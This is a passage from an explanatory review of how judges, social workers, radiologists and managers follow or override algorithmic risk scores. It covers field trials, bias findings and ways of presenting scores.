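In Dane County, the tool on its own was harsher than the judge, particularly towards non-white defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that it would have made significantly more errors about new crime in that group than the judge did. By being more lenient than the tool recommended, the judge spared some non-white defendants unnecessary bail. But Danser and colleagues report that showing the judge the tool's results made no measurable difference to racial fairness. This was presumably because the judge kept departing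 from those results.

In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool changed racial disparities across the state, although they couldn't rule out a moderate increase. In the courts that responded most to the tool, the gap between Black and white defendants grew, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges there were more willing to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores. Statewide, Black defendants' sentences were about 13% longer than those of comparable defendants with the same score. The tool can't explain that whole gap, since judges already sentenced Black defendants more harshly before it was introduced. But the tool's designers left leniency to the judges, and the gap does show that judges were less lenient with Black defendants.

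### Why the results differ

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's distinction between three questions helps explain why a simple tool beat most judges in one city but did worse than the judge in Dane County. They separate whether a tool predicts well, whether it decides better than a judge, and whether a judge decides better with it than without it. A tool can do well on any one of these and badly on the next. Danser and colleagues' trial and the Virginia study address the third question. Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation and the mid-Atlantic study address the second, so their results are compatible with a tool that changes little once judges are free to ignore it.

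Different thresholds may explain much of the remaining disagreement on the second question. In cases where the Dane County judge couldn't see the recommendation, the tool recommended cash bail 36% of the time and the judge imposed it 25% of the time. A system that recommends bail more often than a judge will usually recommend it unnecessarily more often too, even if it ranks defendants by risk just as well. Angelova and colleagues removed this effect by comparing each judge with the tool at the same release rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues kept the county's threshold because they were testing the recommendations a real court would have followed. Their result is a good reason not to automate bail decisions with that system, but it doesn't show that the judge was better at telling who was risky.

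The tools also differed in quality. The mid-Atlantic city built its own tool, tested it on local defendants and updated it several times. A more sophisticated machine-learning model would have reduced misconduct there by only another 0.4 percentage points. Dane County used a tool designed for many places, and it seems to have worked poorly there.

A harder disagreement is about what judges are trying to do. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a reluctance to jail young people affects bail decisions too, regardless of the law. If they are right, researchers such as Kleinberg and colleagues have mistaken some deliberate leniency for bad prediction and overestimated the gains from using an algorithm. Angelova and colleagues tested a version of this by comparing judges with the tool separately for younger and older defendants. If judges did badly only because they were lenient towards the young,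 they should have matched the tool within each age group. Most still did worse, so in that city at least, such leniency can't explain much of their poor record.

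## What happened when social workers, doctors and managers overrode predictions?

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began giving risk scores to the staff who screen calls to its child-protection hotline. A software fault then made many of the scores wrong. This allowed researchers to study how people decide real cases when a score is wrong, which would have been unethical to set up on purpose.

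### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

The call workers decide which reports of possible neglect the county should investigate. They hear what the caller alleges and can look up the family's records, such as earlier reports and arrests. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool turns those records into a score from 1 to 20. One of its models predicts whether the child will enter care outside the home, and the other predicts whether someone will report the child again. The worker sees the highest score that either model gives to any child in the family. A score of 18 or more from the first model triggers a "mandatory" flag, but the worker can decline to investigate if a supervisor approves.

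De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores that workers saw with the scores they should have seen. The scores differed mainly because the software sometimes retrieved zeros instead of the facts on file, so a family with three earlier reports could look like a family with none. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) analyzed 10,946 calls in a longer paper with the same main title. The score was exactly right in 22% of them, too low in 53% and too high in 24%. Most of the errors were small, but 69% of the calls that should have had a mandatory flag didn't get one.

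Workers often made up for scores that were too low. When the tool showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases whose correct score was higher, but around 30% of the rest. They seem to have chosen well, since more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other cases they investigated. When a case should have had a mandatory flag, workers investigated it about as often whether or not the flag appeared, even when the care score was more than 12 points too low.

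Workers were less successful at correcting mistaken flags. In the 2020 analysis, they overrode 43% of mistaken mandatory flags, compared with 34% of all mandatory flags, so most mistaken flags still led to an investigation. Fogliato and colleagues found signs that a mistaken flag made an investigation more likely than in similar cases without one, and that these investigations led to services less often. That would be automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking, but only 41 calls had a mistaken flag, too few to be sure. Overriding a flag was also harder than overriding a low score because it required a supervisor's approval.

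This doesn't show that workers noticed the fault. They had the call and the correct records, and may have made the same judgment they would have made without a score. The fault also didn't affect cases at random, and the underestimated cases may have been riskier than others with the same correct score, in ways that workers could hear on the phone. But workers did use the tool to some extent. After it was introduced, the share of calls they investigated rose from 65% to 77% among those that should have been flagged and fell from 61% to 49% among the rest.

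### A randomised trial in Colorado

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a similar tool in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to review new reports, and they send an investigator to about 30% of the families. For a randomly chosen group of families, the screen showed the team a score from 1 to 20 for each child, based on the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years. It showed no score for the other families. The trial covered 4,681 children.

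The tool summarises a family's history and takes no account of the new allegation. Before the trial, the workers practised on examples that showed why this matters. A child with no history would get a low score even if the caller clearly described sexual abuse, which the county must investigate by law. The score would be high for a child with a long history, even if the new report described nothing that legally counts as abuse or neglect. The tool made no recommendations, so workers couldn't override it in the strict sense, only give its prediction more or less weight.

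Grimon and Mills measured harm with hospital records, which don't depend on the agency's own decisions. They combined six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment into an index. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower among children whose teams could see the score. For comparison, it was 0.46 standard deviations higher among children who entered foster care during the trial than among those who didn't. Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children.

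The evidence for these benefits is fairly weak. The result for the index is only just statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.046), and the result for injuries is not (p = 0.068). The researchers had named the six kinds of visit in advance, but not how they would combine them. The most striking result, a 60% fall in the number of children with extreme levels of harm, wasn't in their original plan either. All six kinds of visit became less common, which is somewhat reassuring, but another trial could easily find a smaller effect.

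Teams with the score seem to have become better at telling which children were in danger, though they didn't investigate more families or become more likely to investigate children with high scores. The children they decided not to investigate later suffered less harm than those whom teams without the score had turned away. When they did investigate, they found an injury in about 11% of cases, up from 6%.

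The teams' notes suggest why. With the score available, teams more often mentioned siblings, custody and what was new about the family's situation. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history and left them more time to consider the new report in light of that history. The benefits were concentrated in difficult cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty.

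Requiring the county to investigate every child with the top score of 20 could have prevented a good deal of harm where teams lacked the tool, but probably less where they could see the score. Among top-scoring children whom teams without the tool chose not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. Where teams could see the score, it was only 0.1 above average, so they had apparently already found most of the children whom the rule would have caught.

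Staff followed the score more closely in a second randomised trial, which covered 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026, *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*). Supervisors who saw a risk score arranged more foster care and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Reports of maltreatment later fell, but this may partly be because children who have left home are less likely to be reported again. In Colorado, neither placements nor repeat reports detectably changed.

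### Racial gaps in investigations

Fogliato and colleagues examined what would have happened if the county had automatically investigated the cases that the Allegheny tool scored highest. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) examined the same question in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

| Share investigated | Fogliato and colleagues: calls involving a Black child / other calls | Stapleton and colleagues: Black children / white children |
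|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 68% / 59% | 50.5% / 42.7% |
| Workers with the tool | 62% / 53% | 50.2% / 43.1% |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 66% / 51% | 67.9% / 50.0% |

In both analyses, the racial gap is much smaller for workers using the tool than for the tool alone. It is 9 points against 15 in Fogliato and colleagues' analysis, and 7.1 against 17.9 in the other. The first comparison is fairer because it keeps the total number of investigations the same. In the second, following the tool alone would have meant investigating 58% of all children, a higher rate than the workers' for either racial group, so part of the wider gap may come from the lower threshold for investigation.

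Fogliato and colleagues attribute this to the workers' use of information other than the score. Workers didn't achieve it by overriding the score more readily for one race than for another. The gap was about as large before the tool arrived, so the workers kept the tool from widening it but did not narrow it.

Stapleton and colleagues corrected their earlier paper after the county sent them better data. The racial comparison hardly changed, but the accuracy comparison reversed. In the first version, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. In the corrected version, the figures were 48.4% and 50.4%, and the researchers no longer think the data show which was more accurate.

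*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) used referrals from 2010 to 2020 and found that the tool itself narrowed the racial gap. Before the tool, calls about Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than calls about white children, and the tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points. It also roughly halved the gap in how often children were in foster care within three months. Two of the three authors helped develop the tool. Fogliato and colleagues did not find that the gap narrowed, but they had only 17 months of data after the launch, and their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a change of 3 points.

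The tool and the workers may each have reduced the other's bias. The narrowing that Rittenhouse and colleagues found was concentrated in high-scoring cases, where the tool's default was to investigate. The 2020 study of the fault found that, in cases that deserved a mandatory flag, investigations rose slightly more for white children than for Black children. So the default may have prompted workers to investigate some white families they would not otherwise have investigated. But if workers had always followed the tool, they would have investigated many more Black families, because those families tended to have higher scores.

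The Colorado trial points in the same direction, though with far fewer Black children. Among children with below-average risk scores, Black children were 60 percentage points more likely than others to face an investigation when the team couldn't see the score. When the team could see it, the rates were similar. Some groups in this comparison contained only about two dozen children. Gaps in harm between advantaged and disadvantaged groups also shrank by half or more, but the change wasn't statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result, which Grimon and Mills later traced to a software problem. They estimate that more Hispanic and low-income children would have been investigated if decisions had followed the tool alone. In Northampton County, Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps.

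A smaller gap isn't necessarily fairer, because the groups may face different risks. Rittenhouse and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Before the tool was introduced, Black children were still about 9 to 10 percentage points more likely than white children to be investigated. Afterward, missed cases and unnecessary investigations became less common in both groups. However, the study judged these mistakes by whether a child later entered foster care, a decision that bias can also affect.

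### Chest X-rays and mammograms

Doctors have had less success than the Colorado teams in combining a prediction with their own judgment. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) asked professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from past cases. The study varied whether they saw a model's predictions and whether they had contextual information, such as the patient's history. According to Angelova and colleagues' summary, the predictions didn't make correct decisions more likely on average unless the radiologists also had the contextual information.

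The model was more accurate than most of the radiologists, so it wasn't the problem. The radiologists tended to give its predictions too little weight compared with their own opinions. They also made the double-counting mistake described earlier, since their opinions and the model's predictions were based on the same image. Confident predictions helped the radiologists, but uncertain ones made their judgments worse.

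An invented example shows how these effects can cancel out. Suppose a radiologist orders another scan whenever she thinks the chance of a collapsed lung is above 30%, and always moves a third of the way from her own estimate towards the model's:

| Patient | Her estimate | Model's estimate | Her new estimate | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a collapsed lung | 20% | 95% | 45% | She orders a scan she would have missed |
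| Has no collapse | 20% | 56% | 32% | She orders an unnecessary scan |
| Has a collapsed lung | 5% | 75% | 28% | She still misses the collapse |

In the first two cases, the prediction corrects one decision and makes another wrong, so her accuracy doesn't change. In the third, she would have been right if she had trusted the model more. No fixed rule for adjusting her estimate can get all three right, so she would have to recognise when the model is more likely to be right than she is. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually best to give each case either to a radiologist or to the model.

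The Swedish mammography trial was more successful and divided the work differently. Normally, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read those with lower scores and two read those with the highest, and the software also marked suspicious areas for them to examine. Interim results showed a 44% cut in reading workload, from 2 readings per woman to about 1.1. Radiologists still decided which women to call back for more tests.

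Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported the full results for about 106,000 women in *The Lancet*. Radiologists supported by AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, with no more false alarms. These percentages are shares of the cancers found at screening or before the next one, so they can rise even when screening misses just as many cancers. For example, if screening finds 74 cancers and another 26 appear before the next appointment, the detection rate is 74%. If screening finds 100 and 26 still appear later, the rate is 79%. In the trial, cancers between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, so it is uncertain how many of the extra cancers found would have caused problems before the next screening.

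The trial compared two whole ways of working, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the marks on the images and how much from giving the riskiest mammograms a second reader. It provides even less evidence about overrides, because the detection rates don't show how often radiologists were right when they decided not to call back a woman with a high score. To find out, researchers would need to follow up those women separately. They would also need a group in which the software alone decided whom to call back, to know whether the radiologists improved on it.

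Doctors also depart from written guidelines, which raises some of the same questions, although a guideline isn't a prediction about one patient. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Abaluck and colleagues on atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes. It found that measurable differences in how much patients would benefit didn't justify most departures from the treatment guidelines, and that many doctors did no better than random choice. However, a 2022 study by Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication, perhaps because they knew more. A doctor has little reason to be careless with her own family's treatment, so at least some of those departures were probably sensible.

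### Managers who overruled a job test

Some of the clearest evidence against overrides comes from hiring. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green (most promising), yellow or red, but managers could still hire whom they liked. After the test was introduced, new employees stayed about 15% longer on average.

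The researchers counted an exception when a manager hired a yellow applicant although a green one was available. When managers had similar applicants to choose from, those who made more exceptions hired employees who left sooner. The opposite would be expected if managers made exceptions because they had spotted something valuable in an interview. A company could apparently have improved its hiring by allowing fewer exceptions.

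The companies didn't randomly assign managers to make more or fewer exceptions, so the comparison depends on the applicants having been as similar as they looked. The main measure was how long employees stayed, but a manager might reasonably prefer someone who would do the job very well for a year to someone who would do it adequately for two. Still, length of stay matters a lot in jobs where people often leave quickly and the employer has to keep training replacements.

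Later field evidence on managers comes mainly from retail, where managers can see a shop's sales whichever product they order. In a 2020 field experiment, Kesavan and Kushwaha studied how letting merchants at an automotive company override a data-driven tool affected profit. They concluded that organisations should reconsider how much discretion they give managers, although the effect varied between groups of products. Fogliato and colleagues also discuss a 2010 study by Van Donselaar and colleagues, in which shop managers changed the order quantities that software had suggested because they were considering in-store handling costs, which the software did not include. Some of these overrides would therefore have looked like mistakes if the researchers had judged them only by the software's goal.

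### Beating the person or beating both

A person working with a model can do better than the person alone and still do worse than the model alone. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 70% of patients correctly, a model 85%, and the doctor using the model 80%. The hospital gains 10 percentage points by giving her the model, but loses 5 by letting her override it. If $P$ is the person's accuracy, $M$ the model's and $C$ that of the two combined, the two comparisons are

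$$C - P \qquad \text{and} \qquad C - \max(P, M)$$

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the meta-analysis mentioned earlier, made both comparisons across 106 experimental studies from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, tended to show gains.

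The combination also tended to do better than either the person or the model alone when the person was the better of the two, and worse than the model alone when the model was better. This may be because people who know a task well are also better at judging when to trust advice about it. The studies in the meta-analysis are older than today's models, so the averages may be out of date.

The field studies don't all answer both questions:

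| Study | Better than people without the model? | Better than both people and model alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Allegheny County | Possibly, from comparisons before and after | Unclear, since the accuracy figures reversed |
| Colorado trial | Yes, on the harm index | Possibly, but the trial had no group where the tool decided |
| Chest X-ray experiment | No, on average | No |
| Swedish mammography trial | Yes, on cancers detected | Not tested |
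| Hiring test | Yes, on length of stay | Probably not, since more exceptions meant worse hires |

Grimon and Mills estimated how much harm children in a Colorado county would have suffered if the county had investigated the 30% with the highest scores, using assumptions that favoured the tool. The teams that had the score still did slightly better than this estimate, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Automation would probably have done worse than the favourable estimate, so it is reasonable to think that the teams improved on the tool, though this is weaker evidence than a direct comparison.

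The right comparison depends on what the organisation could do. Colorado couldn't have let the tool decide, because state law requires some investigations regardless of a family's history, so the useful question was whether the tool helped the teams. An employer that could hire everyone rated green needs to know whether its managers make better hiring decisions than the ratings alone.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026) point out in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that researchers can mismeasure either effect if people change as they use an algorithm. They reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people, 149 of them in medicine, and only 51 dealt with this possibility. Suppose a doctor detects 70% of tumours before using a model and 80% with one, but after months of relying on it she detects only 65% without it. A trial that then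 switches the model on and off at random between patients will show a benefit of 15 points, although she detects only 10 points more than she did before the model was introduced.

The trial could also have underestimated the tool's effect. If the Colorado teams learned from the score to ask better questions about every family, families in the comparison group would have benefited too. Grimon and Mills found no sign of this. The benefit was about the same in each of the first three quarters of the sample, although the estimates are imprecise, and children in the last quarter had too little time in the trial to show much effect.

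### What staff could see and learn

The child-protection workers had a large advantage over the model because they knew what the caller had just alleged. A radiologist reading a chest X-ray has the same image as the model, and without the patient's history she may have little to add except a second opinion. But extra information isn't enough by itself. Hiring managers had met the applicants, and overriding the test still led to worse hires. An interview may leave a strong impression without being a good guide to who will stay in the job. Similarly, the weaker bail judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address.

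Quick feedback doesn't explain who overrode predictions well. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, Allegheny's call screeners didn't learn what happened to families after their decision, whether or not the county investigated, yet they coped well with scores that were too low. Hiring managers could see within months whether a new employee had left, but they kept making exceptions. They couldn't see how long the green applicants they rejected would have stayed, just as judges never learn how detained defendants would have behaved. Radiologists may learn within weeks that a woman they called back didn't have cancer, but a cancer they missed may not appear until a year or more later.

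How the model failed probably mattered more. In Colorado, the workers knew in advance that the score left out the new allegation, so they knew what to add. In Allegheny, the missing facts were still in the records, and a worker who read them could form her own view of the family even if she didn't realise the score was wrong. A radiologist who disagrees with a model about a shadow on a lung has no similar file to check. She knows that one of them is mistaken, but the image that misled the model may be misleading her too. The Allegheny workers would have been in a similar position, with only the call to go on, if the fault had also put zeros in the records on their own screens.

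## Why do people override too little or too much, and what helps?

Someone who works with a risk score can follow it when it is wrong, often because of automation bias. They can also reject it when it is right, often because of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a model's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. The same person can make both mistakes. For example, a benefits officer might accept every fraud flag without opening the file and also distrust every low score.

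### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

*Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) describes two kinds of mistake that automation bias causes. In an omission error, a person fails to notice that the system has gone wrong, as when the fraud model passes a claim with a forged payslip and the officer pays it without looking. In a commission error, a person follows the system without considering evidence against it. The officer would make this error if she refused Dana without reading the letter from the refuge.

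People can trust an algorithm with little reason to. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen) cites research in which people trusted algorithms that the researchers had described as accurate but that gave random information. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

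Lee and colleagues trace algorithm aversion to a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, which found that people relied less on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it still outperformed the human alternative. But people don't necessarily start out averse to algorithms. In a 2019 study by Logg, Minson and Moore, lay participants gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to equivalent advice from a person.

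People can come to rely on a model more or less as they gain experience with it. Wang and Baiocchi cite evidence that a model's early mistakes make people sceptical of it later. They also consider staff who defer to a system more and more, who tire of its alerts and start ignoring them, or who gradually learn when to rely on it. An agency may therefore find a very different level of reliance in the first month than after a year.

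### Letting people adjust a model slightly

Dietvorst and colleagues later found that people accept a flawed model more readily if they can adjust its forecasts slightly. This can improve accuracy even if the adjustments are useless, because people who reject the model fall back on their own forecasts. Suppose a model's forecasts are off by 12 points on average and an employee's own forecasts by 20. If she can move each of the model's forecasts by up to 5 points, her average error can't exceed 17, however badly she adjusts them, which is still better than the 20 she would average alone.

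A tight limit on adjustments also stops people from using decisive facts. If the officer could move Dana's score of 0.62 by only 0.05, the score would stay above the agency's threshold of 0.50, and the refuge's letter would make no difference.

Without such a limit, human involvement can make a system more acceptable but less accurate (Sele and Chugunova, subtitled *Increasing uptake, but decreasing accuracy of automated decision-making*).

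### Can people tell how accurate a score is?

To know when to override, an official needs some idea of when the score is likely to be wrong. In their first experiment, Green and Chen tested this with 554 people recruited online. Each participant estimated the chance that 25 real defendants would miss court or be arrested if released. Some participants also saw a risk score. Their pay depended on the accuracy of their estimates:

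$$\text{reward} = 1 - (p - y)^2$$

Here $p$ is the estimated probability, and $y$ is 1 if the defendant misbehaved and 0 if not. An estimate of 30% scores 0.91 if the defendant behaved well and 0.51 if the defendant misbehaved.

Participants earned an average of 0.756 without the score and 0.786 with it, but they would have earned 0.807 by following the score alone. The more confident people were, the worse they tended to do. The score was considerably more accurate for some participants' sets of defendants than for others', but participants' ratings of its accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it was for the defendants they saw.

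Of the 156 participants who described how they had used the score, the ten who followed it completely averaged 0.81 and the nine who ignored it averaged 0.77. Those who started from the score and adjusted it averaged 0.79, as did those who formed their own view first and then considered the score. Participants chose their own strategies and some groups were tiny, so the comparison is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that people gain from accepting a model's score rather than adjusting it.

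These participants couldn't judge the score's accuracy, which isn't surprising, because nobody told them what the defendants had gone on to do. But in Green and Chen's second experiment, in which 1,156 people assessed defendants and 732 assessed loan applicants, the participants who learned the outcome after every case couldn't judge the score's accuracy either.

People may also respond to the same score differently depending on a defendant's race. In the first experiment, when the score was higher than people's unaided estimates, they moved 68% of the way towards it for Black defendants and 54% for white defendants. However, *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, 2021) found no evidence of such a difference in a similar experiment with 531 people.

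### Scores can change how much risk matters

More accurate estimates of risk don't always lead to better decisions. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) tested whether seeing a risk score also changes how much weight people give to risk. Each of the 2,140 participants received cases about either defendants or applicants for government home-improvement loans. Some saw a risk score and some didn't. Most participants made decisions, while the rest only estimated risk. Asking the same people to do both would have drawn their attention to risk even without a score, so the researchers used the estimators' average to infer how risky the decision-makers thought each person was.

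In the loan task, the score lowered the average estimate of an applicant's risk of default from 38.5% to 24.3% and made the estimates more accurate. Rejections barely changed, at 22.1% without the score and 23.1% with it, because people who saw the score became more cautious. They acted as though a default had become more harmful, although nobody had told them so. For an applicant with a perceived risk of 30%, the chance of rejection was 8.7% without the score and 18.8% with it. In a simulation, better estimates alone would have cut rejections from 22.2% to 14.9%, but the extra caution raised them to 23.2%.

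In the pretrial task, people who saw the score reacted more strongly to differences in risk. They were 6.3 percentage points less likely to detain a defendant with a perceived risk of 30%, and 8.7 points more likely to detain one with a perceived risk of 60%. In the simulation, this reduced detention overall but widened the gap between Black and white defendants from 5.6 to 7.5 points.

The pretrial result may have another explanation. Without a score, people probably disagree more about a defendant's risk, so the group's average estimate is a poorer guide to any one person's estimate. That alone could make decisions look less responsive to risk. This disagreement can't easily explain the loan result, because rejections rose at every level of perceived risk. Green and Chen also report that their findings don't simply reflect people's greater confidence in their estimates. Still, the participants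 were lay people making hypothetical decisions, and officials may behave differently.

The participants didn't seem to notice the change. Those who had seen a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk, even though they gave risk more weight. An agency wouldn't detect the change from its override rate either, because the tool gave only a probability, not a recommendation that people could override.

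### What an override rate can hide

Where tools do make recommendations, override rates vary widely. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring courts to use a risk tool in pretrial decisions. According to Green and Chen, the tool recommended immediate release without money bail for 90% of defendants, but the share released this way rose only to 35% before falling back. Judges therefore rejected at least 61% of those recommendations. The mid-Atlantic bail judges overrode 18% of all recommendations, and Allegheny's call workers overrode 34% of mandatory flags.

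None of these rates shows by itself whether the review works. Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and two officers each override 50, a rate of 5%. One reads the files, corrects 45 errors and wrongly overrides 5 good recommendations. The other picks cases at random and, on average, corrects 5 errors and wrongly overrides 45 good ones. Similarly, a high rate may come from careful staff correcting a bad model or stubborn staff rejecting a good one.

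Staff can also override a tool without leaving any record. Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2022), in *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment*, interviewed professionals at Catalonia's justice department who use a prison risk tool (called RiskEval in the paper, but apparently RisCanvi). Staff fill in 43 items about each prisoner, and the tool turns the answers into risk levels. The professionals said they sometimes offset a high answer on one item with a lower answer on another so that the final score matches their own judgment. The log would show that they agreed with the tool, even though they had chosen its output.

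The same researchers asked people to predict reoffending, showed them an algorithm's prediction, and let them revise their own. Experts in fields such as criminology and prison work changed 37% of their predictions, data scientists 13%, and people recruited online about 26%. We can't tell from these figures whether the experts deferred too much or the data scientists too little, because that depends on how far their first predictions were from the algorithm's and on who was right.

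An agency learns more by comparing how often staff disagree with the tool when they can and can't see its output. In Dane County, disagreement fell only from about 30% to 25% when the judge saw the recommendation. A drop from 30% to 5% would mean the tool was changing many decisions, though not necessarily for the worse. To find out whether the changes were for the worse, an agency needs cases where it knows the score is wrong, like those the software fault created in Allegheny. It could mix some old cases with scores known to be wrong into the queue, though reviewing them would take staff time.

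### Time and blame

Careful review takes time that staff may not have. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, participants spent a median of 10 seconds on each case, even though their pay depended partly on accuracy. Officials presumably take more care, but a heavy caseload limits how much they can read. If an officer gets 60 claims a day and each file takes ten minutes to read properly, reading them all would take ten hours, so she will decide some claims on little more than the score.

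She may also follow recommendations that she thinks are wrong because of how her managers assign blame. Suppose she gets blame $F$ for following a wrong recommendation and $O$ for overriding a correct one. If she thinks the recommendation is wrong with probability $q$, overriding it reduces her expected blame only when

$$q > \frac{O}{F + O}$$

If managers blame an employee equally for following a wrong recommendation and for overriding a correct one, she should override whenever the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. If they blame her four times as much for a mistaken override, she has to be at least 80% sure the recommendation is wrong before overriding it.

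Fear of blame may also lead officials to override in only one direction. Judges in Virginia said that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than detaining someone harmless. If they are right, judges have a reason to accept recommendations to detain and reject recommendations to release. This may partly explain what happened in Kentucky.

Green and Chen also discuss how automation can act as a "moral buffer" that makes people feel less responsible for what they do, and can create a "moral crumple zone" in which the operator takes the blame for the designer's mistakes. The same official could feel little responsibility when she decides and still get all the blame afterwards. Some of the psychologists in Catalonia worried that judges might disregard their professional reports in favour of the tool's result.

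### Showing that a score is uncertain

An applicant who scores 8 out of 10 on one model may score 6 on another that is just as accurate. Lee and colleagues tested whether such differences affected admissions to a selective American university in the 2021–22 cycle. They trained two models to predict whom the university would admit, using slightly different sets of past applications. The models were about equally accurate but gave different scores to 73% of applicants. For each of 19,545 applications, admissions officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random.

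Where the models disagreed, their scores were about two points apart on average. Showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The researchers could rule out an effect much larger than one percentage point. But only about 4% of these applicants got in, so even an effect of one percentage point would improve an applicant's chances by about a quarter.

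It isn't clear why the score mattered so little. Officers may have ignored it, or they may have used it while allowing for its imprecision. The university admitted applicants with high scores more often, but it would probably have done so even if nobody had looked at the scores, because the models were trained on its past decisions.

Conditions at the university also encouraged independent judgement. Officers read essays and recommendation letters, and the university presented the score as a rough guide to where to focus. Lee and colleagues warn that people may behave differently where they have less expertise or discretion. They cite *No Thoughts Just AI*, a 2025 study by Wilson and colleagues, in which biased hiring recommendations from language models changed people's decisions. A consistent bias is also more dangerous than the differences between the two admissions models, because those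 differences favoured each applicant's higher or lower score at random.

Officers in the admissions experiment saw one score and no sign that another model disagreed, so the experiment tested the effect of uncertainty, not of a warning about it. Showing both scores would cost little for an agency that already had two models, but staff would have to work out how to use them. Changes in presentation don't always help. When Portela and colleagues added numbers to risk categories, people became no better at telling reoffenders from others.

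### Highlighting relevant facts

An agency could also show staff a few important facts instead of a score. In Guo and Spiess's housing simulation, choosing ten facts separately for each home cut the simulated reader's losses by more than half compared with showing the same facts for every home.

The benefit of showing people selected facts depends on how they interpret the selection. Suppose an algorithm shows an officer only what is unusual about a claim and doesn't mention any earlier fraud. An officer who understands this rule will infer that there is nothing unusual in the claimant's record, while one who doesn't will assume an average risk of earlier fraud. Guo and Spiess show that a system designed for officers who understand the rule can seriously mislead those who don't, so they recommend designing for people who take the facts at face value.

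The simulation involved no people, and the closest test that did is a version of Green and Chen's second experiment that listed the facts that pushed the score up or down. These explanations didn't make people's estimates significantly more accurate than the score alone. In the loan task, people who saw them relied more on the score when it was more accurate, but in the pretrial task they relied on it less.

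Highlighting might still work better without a score beside it. The main drawback is that staff may miss what the algorithm leaves out. The algorithm can't highlight Dana's letter if the letter isn't in its data, so the officer would still need the full file and time to read it.

### Asking for a judgement before showing the score

In another version of the second experiment, participants estimated the risk themselves, then saw the score and could revise their estimate. Of the versions tested, this one gave the best results in both tasks:

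| Method | Average reward, defendants | Average reward, loans |
|---|---|---|
| Person without the score | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Person with the score | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Person estimates first, then sees the score | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Person with the score, told each outcome afterwards | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Score alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |
| Answering 30% every time | 0.781 | 0.806 |

The last row follows from the share of people in each sample who misbehaved or defaulted, and isn't from the paper. Someone who gave every defendant the same 30% estimate would have done about as well as the people who estimated first. That estimate would be useless to a court because it doesn't distinguish between defendants, so small differences in the average reward are a poor guide to who would make better decisions.

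People also seem to have learned from estimating first. Their initial estimates averaged 0.772, better than those of people who never saw a score. The gap between Black and white defendants in how far people departed from the score also shrank, from 2.3 to 0.6 percentage points.

Fogliato and colleagues tested the same remedy and found almost no difference in accuracy. People who estimated first ended up closer to the score than those who saw it immediately, the opposite of what would happen if seeing it early anchored people to it. Everyone in the study had already practised on 14 cases and learned the outcomes, which may have left less room for improvement. Fogliato and colleagues also used a much stricter test of statistical significance, which Green and Chen's improvement would have failed.

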